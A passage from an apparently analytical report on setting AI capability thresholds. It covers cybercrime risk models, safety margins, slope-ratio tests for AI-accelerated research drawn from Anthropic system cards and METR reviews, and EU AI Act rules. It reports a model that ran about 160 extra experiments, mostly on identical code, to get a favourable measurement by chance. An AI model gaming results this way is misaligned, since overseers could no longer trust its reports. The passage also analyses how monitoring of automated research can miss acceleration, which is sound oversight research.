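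Anterola and colleagues make the broadest estimate, which covers all cybercrime. They start from about $500 billion of damage a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year, about 73% of it through low-skill crimes such as phishing and common malware. Nearly all the inputs apart from the starting total are their own assumptions, and they leave out any benefit to defenders. If AI-assisted defence prevented three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the added damage would fall to $30.7 billion a year.

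The paper compares the result with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law, and concludes that public access would exceed it even if annual cybercrime losses started at only $100 billion. The arithmetic is right, but the benchmark is very strict. In the law, $1 billion is the damage from one incident, while the paper's total covers a year of mostly small crimes. Measured against the paper's own starting figure, a model would fail if it made cybercrime 0.2% worse, and ordinary software might fail that test too. A limit on the chance of one very large attack would be closer to the law's purpose.

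They conclude that the evidence in biology is too thin to give any number. Some steps in making and releasing a pathogen are physical, so an AI model that gives perfect advice may barely change the overall chance of success. Other steps have several routes. If an attacker could obtain a pathogen in three independent ways, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%. A risk model that includes only one route would greatly underestimate the danger.

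Risk modelling is still the only one of the four methods that estimates harm, and it shows which assumption people disagree about. But risk models may become harder to build. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as criminals come to use AI routinely, which would leave no baseline.

### Rating what an attack demands

Demand profiles could give an earlier and cheaper warning. A security expert would list the steps of an attack, and raters would score each step on the ADeLe rubrics. Testers would then compare those levels with a model's ability profile to estimate its chance of completing each step, before anyone built a cyber range.

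Suppose an attack has five steps, each limited by a single ability at level 3, and a model is at level 5 on each of those abilities. With a slope of 1, the model has an 88% chance at each step and a 53% chance of completing all five. If the raters scored every step one level too low and the steps really demand level 4, the chance of completing all five falls to 21%. If they scored every step one level too high, it rises to 78%. GPT-4o and the human raters typically differed by about one level on individual questions, so an error of this size is quite likely for a single step.

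The list of steps may also be wrong. AISI's hardest range had no planned route, and the models worked out their own. Rating the steps that the designers expected would have given little information about the route a model took.

This method is therefore too weak to set a threshold by itself. Testers could still use it to identify which ability currently prevents a model from carrying out a scenario, and then watch that ability. If the obstacle is knowledge of virology, for example, a rise in general reasoning is less worrying than a rise in that knowledge. To check the method, researchers would rate the steps of The Last Ones, predict where each model gets stuck, and compare the predictions with AISI's records.

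### How much margin to leave

Once a regulator has decided where danger begins, the line for action should be lower. The gap has to cover progress between tests, errors in the score, and improvements that users discover later:

$$\text{margin} = g\,t + e + h$$

Here $g$ is the yearly growth of the index, $t$ is the time between tests in years, $e$ is measurement error, and $h$ is the later gain from better harnesses.

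At 14 points a year, scores rise 3.5 points in the three months between tests. A finished model doesn't improve, but a company that keeps training it may have a much better one before the next test. Progress is also uneven. The ECI scores of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, released about four months apart, differ by 6.6 points, or about 5 points a quarter.

Measurement error adds about 3.3 points, the distance from Claude Fable 5's score to the top of its 90% interval. Later gains are the hardest to predict. A better harness that raised benchmark scores by 10 percentage points would add 2 to 5 ECI points, depending on the benchmark.

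The total is about 9 to 12 points, or roughly eight to ten months of progress. If danger began at 170, the company would have to act between 158 and 161, about where GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were in the spring of 2026. This would be a heavy burden, because the safeguards would apply to many models still well below the dangerous level. Monthly testing is probably the easiest way to reduce that burden, since it would cut the allowance for progress from 3.5 points to about 1.2.

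Models with public weights need a larger margin because users can keep improving the harness or retraining the model for years, and the company can't withdraw it. None of these allowances covers uncertainty about where danger begins, which for The Last Ones could be larger than the whole margin.

### Tendencies, access and defences

A more capable model isn't always more dangerous. A very capable model that a company uses only internally may cause less harm than a weaker one that anyone can download. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for continually estimating AI risk, defines risk as the expected amount of harm over a period. It concludes that risk isn't a fixed property of a model, because it can change with the computing resources available or the conditions of use. If so, no score can mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

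This is a serious objection to any capability threshold, whether human-indexed or model-centric, but it is stronger for some of the three missing factors than for others. Access can be included in the calculation, as Anterola and colleagues do by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for public access, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for public weights. On their assumptions, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year.

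Restricting access may offset rising capability for less time than it seems to. Suppose harm is proportional to the completion rate on The Last Ones. If a company cuts exposure tenfold, the completion rate can rise from 3% to 30% without increasing expected harm. On the curve fitted earlier, that rise takes only 3.8 ECI points, or about three months of progress. The curve is too uncertain to rely on the exact figure, but the steeper the true curve is, the sooner rising capability cancels out the restrictions.

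Defences are harder to include because they differ between targets and change over time. An old threshold could become too strict if defences improve, or too loose if a new kind of attack appears. A regulator can only state which defences the threshold assumes and recalculate the threshold when those defences change.

A model's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, also affect what it does with its abilities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measure these on a scale similar to IRT's. More ability always improves the chance of success in IRT, but a model can have too much or too little of a tendency. They therefore multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

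$$P(\text{success}) = A \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta - b_l)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u - \theta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the model's tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and $a$ is the slope. The factor $A$ makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the range. The slope is steeper when the range is narrow, so that the chance is roughly 50% at either limit.

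Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. They consider a risk aversion of −3 to 1 suitable. With a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, while a model at 3 does so only about 4% of the time, however good it is at arithmetic.

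Researchers tested four tendencies: risk aversion, introversion, answering questions beyond one's knowledge, and a preference for red over blue. They pushed models from six families in either direction on each tendency and could measure how far it shifted. Scores from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. This shows that researchers can measure tendencies systematically, but not yet that they can measure dangerous ones, such as a willingness to deceive, because the tests were easy multiple-choice questions with little at stake.

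The experiment also shows how easily someone can change a model's tendencies. If a criminal can push a model towards compliance, its usual caution does little to protect other people. Good tendencies are therefore a weak reason to raise a threshold for misuse. They matter more when the danger is that a model will do harm without being told to, as long as the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use.

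In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) offer a way to deal with all three factors. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that limit to help set capability thresholds. Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, a failure that prevents a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to any member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

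A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable after it has built the model. But it also gives the company a reason to estimate the risk as low, and somebody has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make that decision. Because AI risk estimates were so unreliable in 2024, they recommended that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and treat risk estimates as one consideration among several.

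That is still good advice. Jackson and colleagues found no agreed method of AI risk modelling in September 2026, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes research on measures of frontier AI risk as limited. But setting a risk limit can improve a capability threshold, because the regulator has to state its assumptions about access and defences. If the regulator sets a threshold of 170 on the assumption that a company checks every customer, the company can't rely on that threshold after publishing the model's weights.

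## Using a change of pace as the threshold

Under a threshold on the pace of progress, a company acts when capability starts to grow faster than before, whatever its current level. This avoids having to decide where danger begins, as a fixed score would require. The aim is to detect AI speeding up its own development, because each generation of models could then help build the next one sooner, and safety work might not keep up.

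The system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5 describes two ways a model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first is human-indexed, and is met if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI. A model-centric scale seems well suited to this second test.

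### Two lines and a ratio

The method starts with the best models' index scores, plotted by date. An analyst picks a date as the breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the slopes:

$$R = \frac{\text{slope after the breakpoint}}{\text{slope before the breakpoint}}$$

If $R$ is 2, the pace has doubled. Unlike a fixed score, the ratio isn't affected by the choice of anchor models, because changing the scale's zero point or unit changes both slopes by the same factor. But it does depend on the top of the scale being as accurate as the rest, and hard benchmarks are scarce there.

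Ho and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data. In one example, they invented 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, with capability growing faster after a certain date. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The detection program had only these scores, so it had to estimate the models' capabilities, find the date when growth changed, and decide whether the ratio of the two growth rates was high enough to count.

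With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

False alarms are the main problem. When the simulated pace never changed, the program still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real doubling had a 10% chance of happening in each period and the program always caught it, 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so only 23% of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the program for flagging possible accelerations that people should investigate.

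A real acceleration can also have a cause other than AI automating its own development. On actual data, the program found a breakpoint in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95 and just under the paper's threshold of 2. The paper links the faster progress after that year to reasoning models and doesn't suggest that this automation had begun.

### The jump in April 2026

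Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview was the first to use this measure. The model had saturated most of the company's older tests of research skill, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short of the threshold.

Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models have been tested on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak and AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. To measure the trend, Anthropic uses only its own models that set a new high, each at its best setting.

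Mythos Preview was clearly above the old trend, but the ratio of the new slope to the old one depended on the breakpoint. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6.

A little algebra shows why the range is so wide. Suppose that the later line starts on the old trend at the breakpoint and ends at the newest model. If that model is $x$ points above the old trend, the old slope is $g$ points a year, and $t$ is the time since the breakpoint in years, then

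$$R = 1 + \frac{x}{g\,t}$$

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old trend of 13.6 points a year. With those figures, the ratio of the new pace to the old is 3.6 if the breakpoint was two months earlier, about when Opus 4.6 came out. It is 2.1 if the breakpoint was four and a half months earlier, at Opus 4.5, and 1.4 if it was a year earlier. The jump is the same each time, so a rule such as "act if the ratio exceeds 2" would mean little unless it also fixed the breakpoint and the way models are dated. Anthropic staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and dating models by first internal use could change the ratio.

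The formula also shows how hard it is to tell a single jump from a lasting change. If the pace had permanently doubled, the best model would be 5.8 points above the old trend after about five months. A single jump of 5.8 points would put it there immediately. The two cases separate only later. After a year, a lasting doubling would put the best model 13.6 points above the old trend, while a single jump would leave it 5.8 points above.

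Anthropic acknowledged that the error bars were "quite large" because most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. It calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This captures some of the effect of benchmark choice, but only among benchmarks Anthropic already tracks. The company also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and refitted the index as of each past release to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. The upward bend remained, though its size varied a lot.

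### Anthropic's four reasons

The range of ratios included 2, so the measure couldn't show whether the pace had doubled. It also couldn't show the cause of any change. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling and gave four reasons, which it called independent.

To find out where the gains came from, Anthropic first interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details are commercially sensitive research. It gave external reviewers more information.

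Interviews are a sensible way to find out, since no benchmark records who had an idea. But staff may know where a breakthrough came from and still miss an effect spread across their work, such as AI-written code that let them try more ideas each week. Anthropic's claim covers only "the gains we can identify", so it may leave out such effects. The company would also have had to act if it had judged that the threshold was crossed. The claim may still be true, since a larger training run or a new method could easily produce a jump of this size, but most readers have to take the central point on trust.

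Anthropic's next reason was that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the help earlier models gave in building it, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will do for its successors. This is correct, but it isn't evidence about what caused the bend. If Opus 4.6 had doubled the pace of research, Anthropic would already have crossed its threshold without noticing, which would be worse.

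The delay undermines the measure more than it undermines Anthropic's verdict. A model's effect on research can't appear in the trend until its successor is finished. Mythos 5 came out in June, about three and a half months after staff began using Mythos Preview. Detecting a change would take another two to three months, so the warning would come about six months late. At twice the old pace, capability would by then have risen as much as it normally does in a year.

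The third argument concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as with no AI (the geometric mean of their answers). Anthropic argues that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity increase about ten times as large.

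That estimate depends on the elasticity of progress, which is the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers' output rises by 1%. If the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is constant, multiplying output by $U$ multiplies the pace of progress by $U^{\varepsilon}$. Anthropic doesn't state a value for $\varepsilon$, but if doubling the pace takes about 40 times the output, $\varepsilon$ is roughly 0.19.

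| Elasticity | Pace of progress when output is 4 times as high | Output needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times | 38 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |

So Anthropic is right that the pace falls short of doubling for any elasticity below 0.5, but how far short depends heavily on a number that outsiders can't check. The survey probably errs in the other direction. It was an informal, opt-in poll on the company's chat system with 130 responses, and METR later said it suspected that the staff had overestimated. Since earlier models presumably helped less than Mythos Preview, a factor of four is a generous upper limit on their possible contribution to the bend.

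Finally, Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is a good reason to be cautious about enthusiastic first reports, though Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed. The follow-up also covers only the weeks after the model existed, so it doesn't show how the company built it.

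Of the four arguments, only the interviews directly address what caused the bend. The productivity survey supports them indirectly, and the other two arguments are about which model was responsible for the bend and how useful the new model is.

The most important factor in Anthropic's decision, ahead of any of these, was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them. Anthropic calls this a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and admits that the basis for it is hard to explain to outsiders. It published examples of the model's failures, including one in which the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a favourable measurement by chance. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance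 of doing so after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### What the trend did next

Later models were the first real test of whether the pace had changed. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about a point above the old trend. This is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview had accelerated research, because Opus 4.7 came too soon afterward to have benefited much from that model. Claude Opus 4.8 was on the old trend.

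Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were above it. In the July system card, Anthropic reported its highest measured score yet for Opus 5 but treated the model as "non-frontier" because the score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. Opus 5 therefore had no effect on the slope ratio. The choice is reasonable, but it shows that Anthropic decides which models count towards its own threshold.

By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, compared new models with the old trend line instead of reporting a new ratio. Anthropic recalculates all scores with each edition of the index, so the earlier ones had changed:

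| Model | Release | AECI in the July card | AECI in the September card | 95% interval in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was probably a single jump that raised the whole trend, and that progress then continued at about the old rate. The September scores fit this conclusion. They rose 2.5 points in just under three months, or about 11 points a year, whereas a doubled pace would have added more than 6 points in that time. But the intervals are 9 to 11 points wide, and Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points between the two editions although the model had not changed. The data therefore favour a single jump but don't rule out a lasting acceleration.

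Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as summarised in the company's September card, rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. The concrete tests had saturated, and the company saw early signs of possible acceleration. It based that assessment partly on internal measures that it redacted from the public version, and it warned that these measures lag behind events.

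The August report also said that internal use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. The measure can miss this contribution, which is a serious gap. Suppose that human researchers are finding improvements at only half their former rate because the easy ones are gone, and that AI makes up the difference. The slope ratio would be 1 and the threshold would not be reached, although half of all progress would now depend on AI. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't automating research.

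The trend may also leave out the most relevant models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model. The September trend apparently excludes it, since the card calls Opus 5 the previous frontier. If so, a company could build a much stronger model, use it for research and see no change in the published slope. A threshold meant to detect AI improving AI would have to include models from the day staff start using them.

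### Whether METR's criticisms apply

In May 2026, METR published a review of what Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report said about automated research. The report, which covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

Most of METR's criticisms concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests of the model.

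The review doesn't criticise the slope ratio, which Anthropic introduced two months after the February report. One of METR's objections supports using something like it. The February argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it, and a measure of pace could in principle detect that. However, METR also asked for indicators that give earlier warning, which the slope doesn't provide because it can't be calculated until the next model appears.

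The criticisms of the survey do apply to how Anthropic interpreted the ratio in April. The survey was again very small, with 18 people, and this time Anthropic skipped the follow-up conversations that had lowered the numbers for the previous model. The productivity argument also depended on a survey. METR's doubts about self-reports therefore weaken the evidence Anthropic used to explain the bend, though they don't affect how the bend was calculated.

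Outside reviewers have relied on similar sources. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists private material from Anthropic, including some results of the company's internal monitoring for acceleration and details of its follow-up with survey participants. For Mythos 5.1, METR looked at scores on 212 benchmarks, ran a few tests of its own, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a staff member. The model did much better than its predecessors in one competition to train a small language model quickly. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills relevant to AI research, but still rated the model below experts at research judgement and so thought it unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks.

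In April the slope ratio showed that something unusual had happened, but people had to work out the cause, mostly through interviews, surveys and their own experience of the model. A change of pace can therefore be a good trigger for an investigation, but it is too ambiguous to trigger safeguards automatically. A regulator who relied on it would need access to the researchers and the unredacted measures, because no one can tell from the published scores whether the change came from a clever human idea or the beginning of automated research.

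## Explaining the threshold and writing it into rules

An official who enforces a threshold has to understand it, defend it in public, check whether companies comply, and win if a company goes to court. Experts seem to care most about the checking. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2 (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They also wanted thresholds that regulators update often (1.47), can enforce (1.46) and can justify (1.42). Ease of communication ranked seventh of eight qualities, and being quantitative ranked last (0.62).

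Only about a quarter of the respondents worked in the public sector. A minister who has to explain why a company can't release its product might care more about plain wording. The four instruments do well on different points:

| | Understanding it | Defending it in public | Checking compliance | Likely legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test | Easy, because the result describes an event | Strong, because the event resembles the harm | Hard for outsiders, who need the model and the simulated target | The scenario is unrealistic, or ten runs are too few |
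| IRT scale | Hard without sample questions | Weak, unless the questions concern the danger itself | Requires a record of every answer | The wrong models calibrated the questions |
| Demand profile | Fairly easy, because each level has a description and examples | Moderate, because its link to real attacks is unproven | Fairly easy with public questions and a fixed rater | The ratings are too high or too low |
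| Composite index | Hard, because the number means nothing alone | Weak, unless a threat test backs it up | Fairly easy for released models, from public scores and code | The score changes when the index does |

The easiest results to explain are also the most expensive to produce. An index is much cheaper to apply to every new model, but its scores are abstract, so several researchers have tried to translate them into something familiar.

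### Turning a score into jumps or hours

Someone who has used two well-known models can judge a third by comparison. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest measuring capability in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one jump is 1.05 units, or about 25 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a jump above GPT-4.

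This gives an official a rough sense of how big a difference is, but not of what the difference means for safety. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people's impressions of models are vague, and that it is unclear what a model two jumps beyond today's best could do. The unit will also become less useful as fewer officials remember using GPT-4.

Their other translation is into METR's time horizon. If $C$ is a model's capability on their scale, then

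$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The formula gives about 180 for GPT-5, which must be in minutes, since METR's own estimates for that model are between two and four hours. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks usually predicted horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data.

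Both translations can be applied to the ECI by converting its points back to the older scale:

| ECI | Model at that level | Jumps above GPT-5 | Time horizon by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | GPT-5 | 0 | 3 hours |
| 160 | | 0.4 | 14 hours |
| 167 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.7 | 42 hours |
| 170 | | 0.8 | 67 hours |

METR calls readings above 16 hours on its January suite unreliable, and by this formula 16 hours corresponds to an ECI of about 161. Several current models score above 161, and a danger threshold would probably be above it too. So the translation becomes impossible to check at about the level where a regulator would need it.

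Hours also look more exact than they are. Each ECI point adds about 17% to the horizon, so an interval six points wide covers a 2.5-fold range of hours. The possible error in METR's human times, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, adds to that uncertainty.

Even the word "week" can mislead. Ho and colleagues forecast a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and translate it as a time horizon of 17 weeks. By their formula, 4.4 is about 1,900 hours, which is 48 weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of 168 hours. They seem to have counted round-the-clock weeks, since a capability just a tenth of a unit higher would give about 17 of them. An official would probably read "17 weeks" as four months of someone's work, but 17 round-the-clock weeks is well over a year of work at 40 hours a week.

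### Levels based on the world's population

Demand profiles seem easier to explain in plain terms. Under ADeLe's rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can do tasks at each level of difficulty as at the level below, so an official could describe a level 4 task as one that roughly one person in 3,000 can do. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested this rule and tried to correct it.

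The researchers collected text questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a public reasoning test called ICAR, and a two-minute test that 168,415 British adults took for UK Biobank. A language model rated each question on the ADeLe rubrics. Nobody has put these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers asked five language models to estimate the worldwide success rates. In one prompt, they gave a maths question that 19% of 15-year-olds in PISA answered correctly and asked what share of people worldwide would get it right, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and illness.

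For each ability, they then fitted a line through the average estimated difficulty at each level. The slope gives a base, $B$, the factor by which success falls from one level to the next.

| Ability | Estimated base | How much rarer success is at level 4 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's assumption | 10 | 1,000 times |
| Volume (time needed) | 32 | about 33,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | about 5,000 times |
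| Judging one's own thinking | 6.7 | about 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130 times |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | about 5 times |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | about 4 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2 times |

If these estimates are right, level 4 means something quite different for each ability, so a rule that set the same level for all of them would be much stricter on some than on others. After the correction, current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in their other abilities.

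The estimates are shaky, though. To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave the language models one group's results, such as those of younger participants, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, which was better than assuming that everyone did as well as the group (about 7 points). On TIMSS, the models seem to have done worse than that assumption. Their average error was about the same (12 to 16 points, compared with 13), but their predictions correlated less with the true results (0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83).

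The errors also depended on the country. In a group that included the United States, England and Australia, predictions correlated at about 0.59 with the real results. In a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. But most people live outside the English-speaking countries where it works, which is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the world.

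The five models also disagreed about the world as a whole. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates for the world were on average about 9 points from the pupils' actual results, while the other four models' were 43 to 45 points away. No one knows the true figure for the world, so we can't tell which estimates are closer. Some fitted lines are also implausible. The one for spatial reasoning implies that fewer than 3% of people could answer a level-1 question.

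Romero and colleagues compare their choice of reference to the metre, which people also defined by convention and can now use to measure anything. This is a fair defence of having a human reference, but anyone can check a metre rule, while this reference consists of estimates that change with the language model. The world population also includes babies and people with dementia, as they note, which makes "human level" easier for an AI system to reach. The relevant people for a danger threshold are those who might carry out an attack.

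### The OECD's five levels

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published nine AI capability indicators, for abilities such as language, problem solving, vision and handling objects. Each has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* places the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 in language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 in the other five.

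The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives a good argument for a human scale. Human abilities barely change over time, so the scale should stay informative until AI surpasses them, while a scale made only of benchmarks can quickly go out of date. It also argues that benchmark results alone are unclear to non-experts. Plain descriptions of each level have practical uses too: the OECD has since matched the indicators to the requirements of different occupations, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

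The OECD's five-level scales would make poor danger thresholds, however. They describe the best that AI as a whole can do, but a rule has to apply to a particular model. For creativity, the OECD puts AI at level 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, but it puts language models at level 2. Because there are so few levels, a model could also become much more dangerous without moving up. The scales aren't always consistent with one another, and some compare AI with average people while others compare it with experts. Where no suitable test exists, the levels depend on the judgement of the OECD's experts.

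A label that compares AI with people has the same faults as other human-indexed measures. It again raises the question of which people to use, and it stops being informative once models surpass them. Placing groups of people on the index itself, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did, has the same faults, because the groups' positions changed from one run to the next.

An inaccurate label is riskier in a rule than in an explanatory note. Suppose a rule applies to models with an ECI of 160 or more, and a note adds that this is roughly a 14-hour time horizon. If the true figure is 6 hours or 33, the note is misleading, but the rule still covers the same models. If the rule instead sets the threshold at 14 hours, the error changes which models it covers. A court might still use the note to interpret the rule, so the note should state that it is only an illustration.

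### A legal line that moves with the frontier

The EU's AI Act already compares models with other models. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and one way for a model to qualify is to have "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the leading general-purpose models, with no comparison to people. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that matching the leading models isn't enough, because a model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act separately defines it.

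The line rises whenever someone releases a better model. Suppose regulators counted a model as among the most advanced if it scored within five ECI points of the leader. The line would have been at 145 in August 2025, when these duties took effect and GPT-5 led with 150. By September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached 167, the line would have risen to 162. A new model scoring 155 would then fall below it, despite being more capable than any model that existed when the duties began.

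With a moving line, regulators don't have to work out where danger begins, and the test never becomes obsolete. In cybersecurity the line may even rise with the level at which models become dangerous, because defenders can use last year's best models too. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer because a better one exists. Conversely, if every model were harmless, the best of them would still match the frontier, and only the separate requirement of systemic risk would exempt it. The safe reference model in the EU's Code of Practice doesn't move automatically with the frontier, because its line changes only when a regulator accepts a new reference.

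In practice the Act relies heavily on compute, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can calculate that number before training ends, and the result doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks or on whether the model performs at its full ability. Participants in a public consultation that ran alongside the survey by Schuett and colleagues gave similar reasons for using compute, and some added that it is easy to enforce. However, 25 of the 45 participants objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 said such limits quickly go out of date. The experts in the main survey strongly agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). They were most divided over the statement about whether to have compute thresholds at all.

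Reasoning models add to the difficulty, because part of their ability comes from computation after training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) doubts that the Act's wording covers this without being stretched quite far. The threshold also misses some specialised models. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the limit. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate it anyway. The Act allows this based on other criteria, which mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. A general index wouldn't catch protein models either, because they can't take most of its tests.

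### Europe's proposed benchmark index

The Commission's guidelines for developers repeat the compute limit, but the Act also provides for benchmarks to supplement it. In October 2025 the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), announced a collection of studies by outside experts on how to apply these parts of the Act. The studies do not represent the Commission's position. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), proposes a composite index.

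The method uses a handful of benchmarks, such as tests of graduate-level science, hard maths and programming. Principal component analysis finds the weight for each benchmark, and the method then compares a model's weighted score with that of a reference model. The worked example uses four benchmarks and more than 30 models, with GPT-4o as the reference, but the regulator would make the real choice. To save money, a model that does badly on one benchmark wouldn't have to take the rest.

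Which models the rule covers depends mostly on the reference model. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, or about 129 on the ECI, which is 38 points below GPT-6 Astra. If a regulator kept GPT-4o as the reference, the rule would by now cover many ordinary models. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, threshold and test procedure every six months. If the reference were always the most capable model, the threshold would rise by about 7 ECI points at each revision. That would suit the Act's definition, but it would steadily raise how capable a model can be without being subject to the extra duties.

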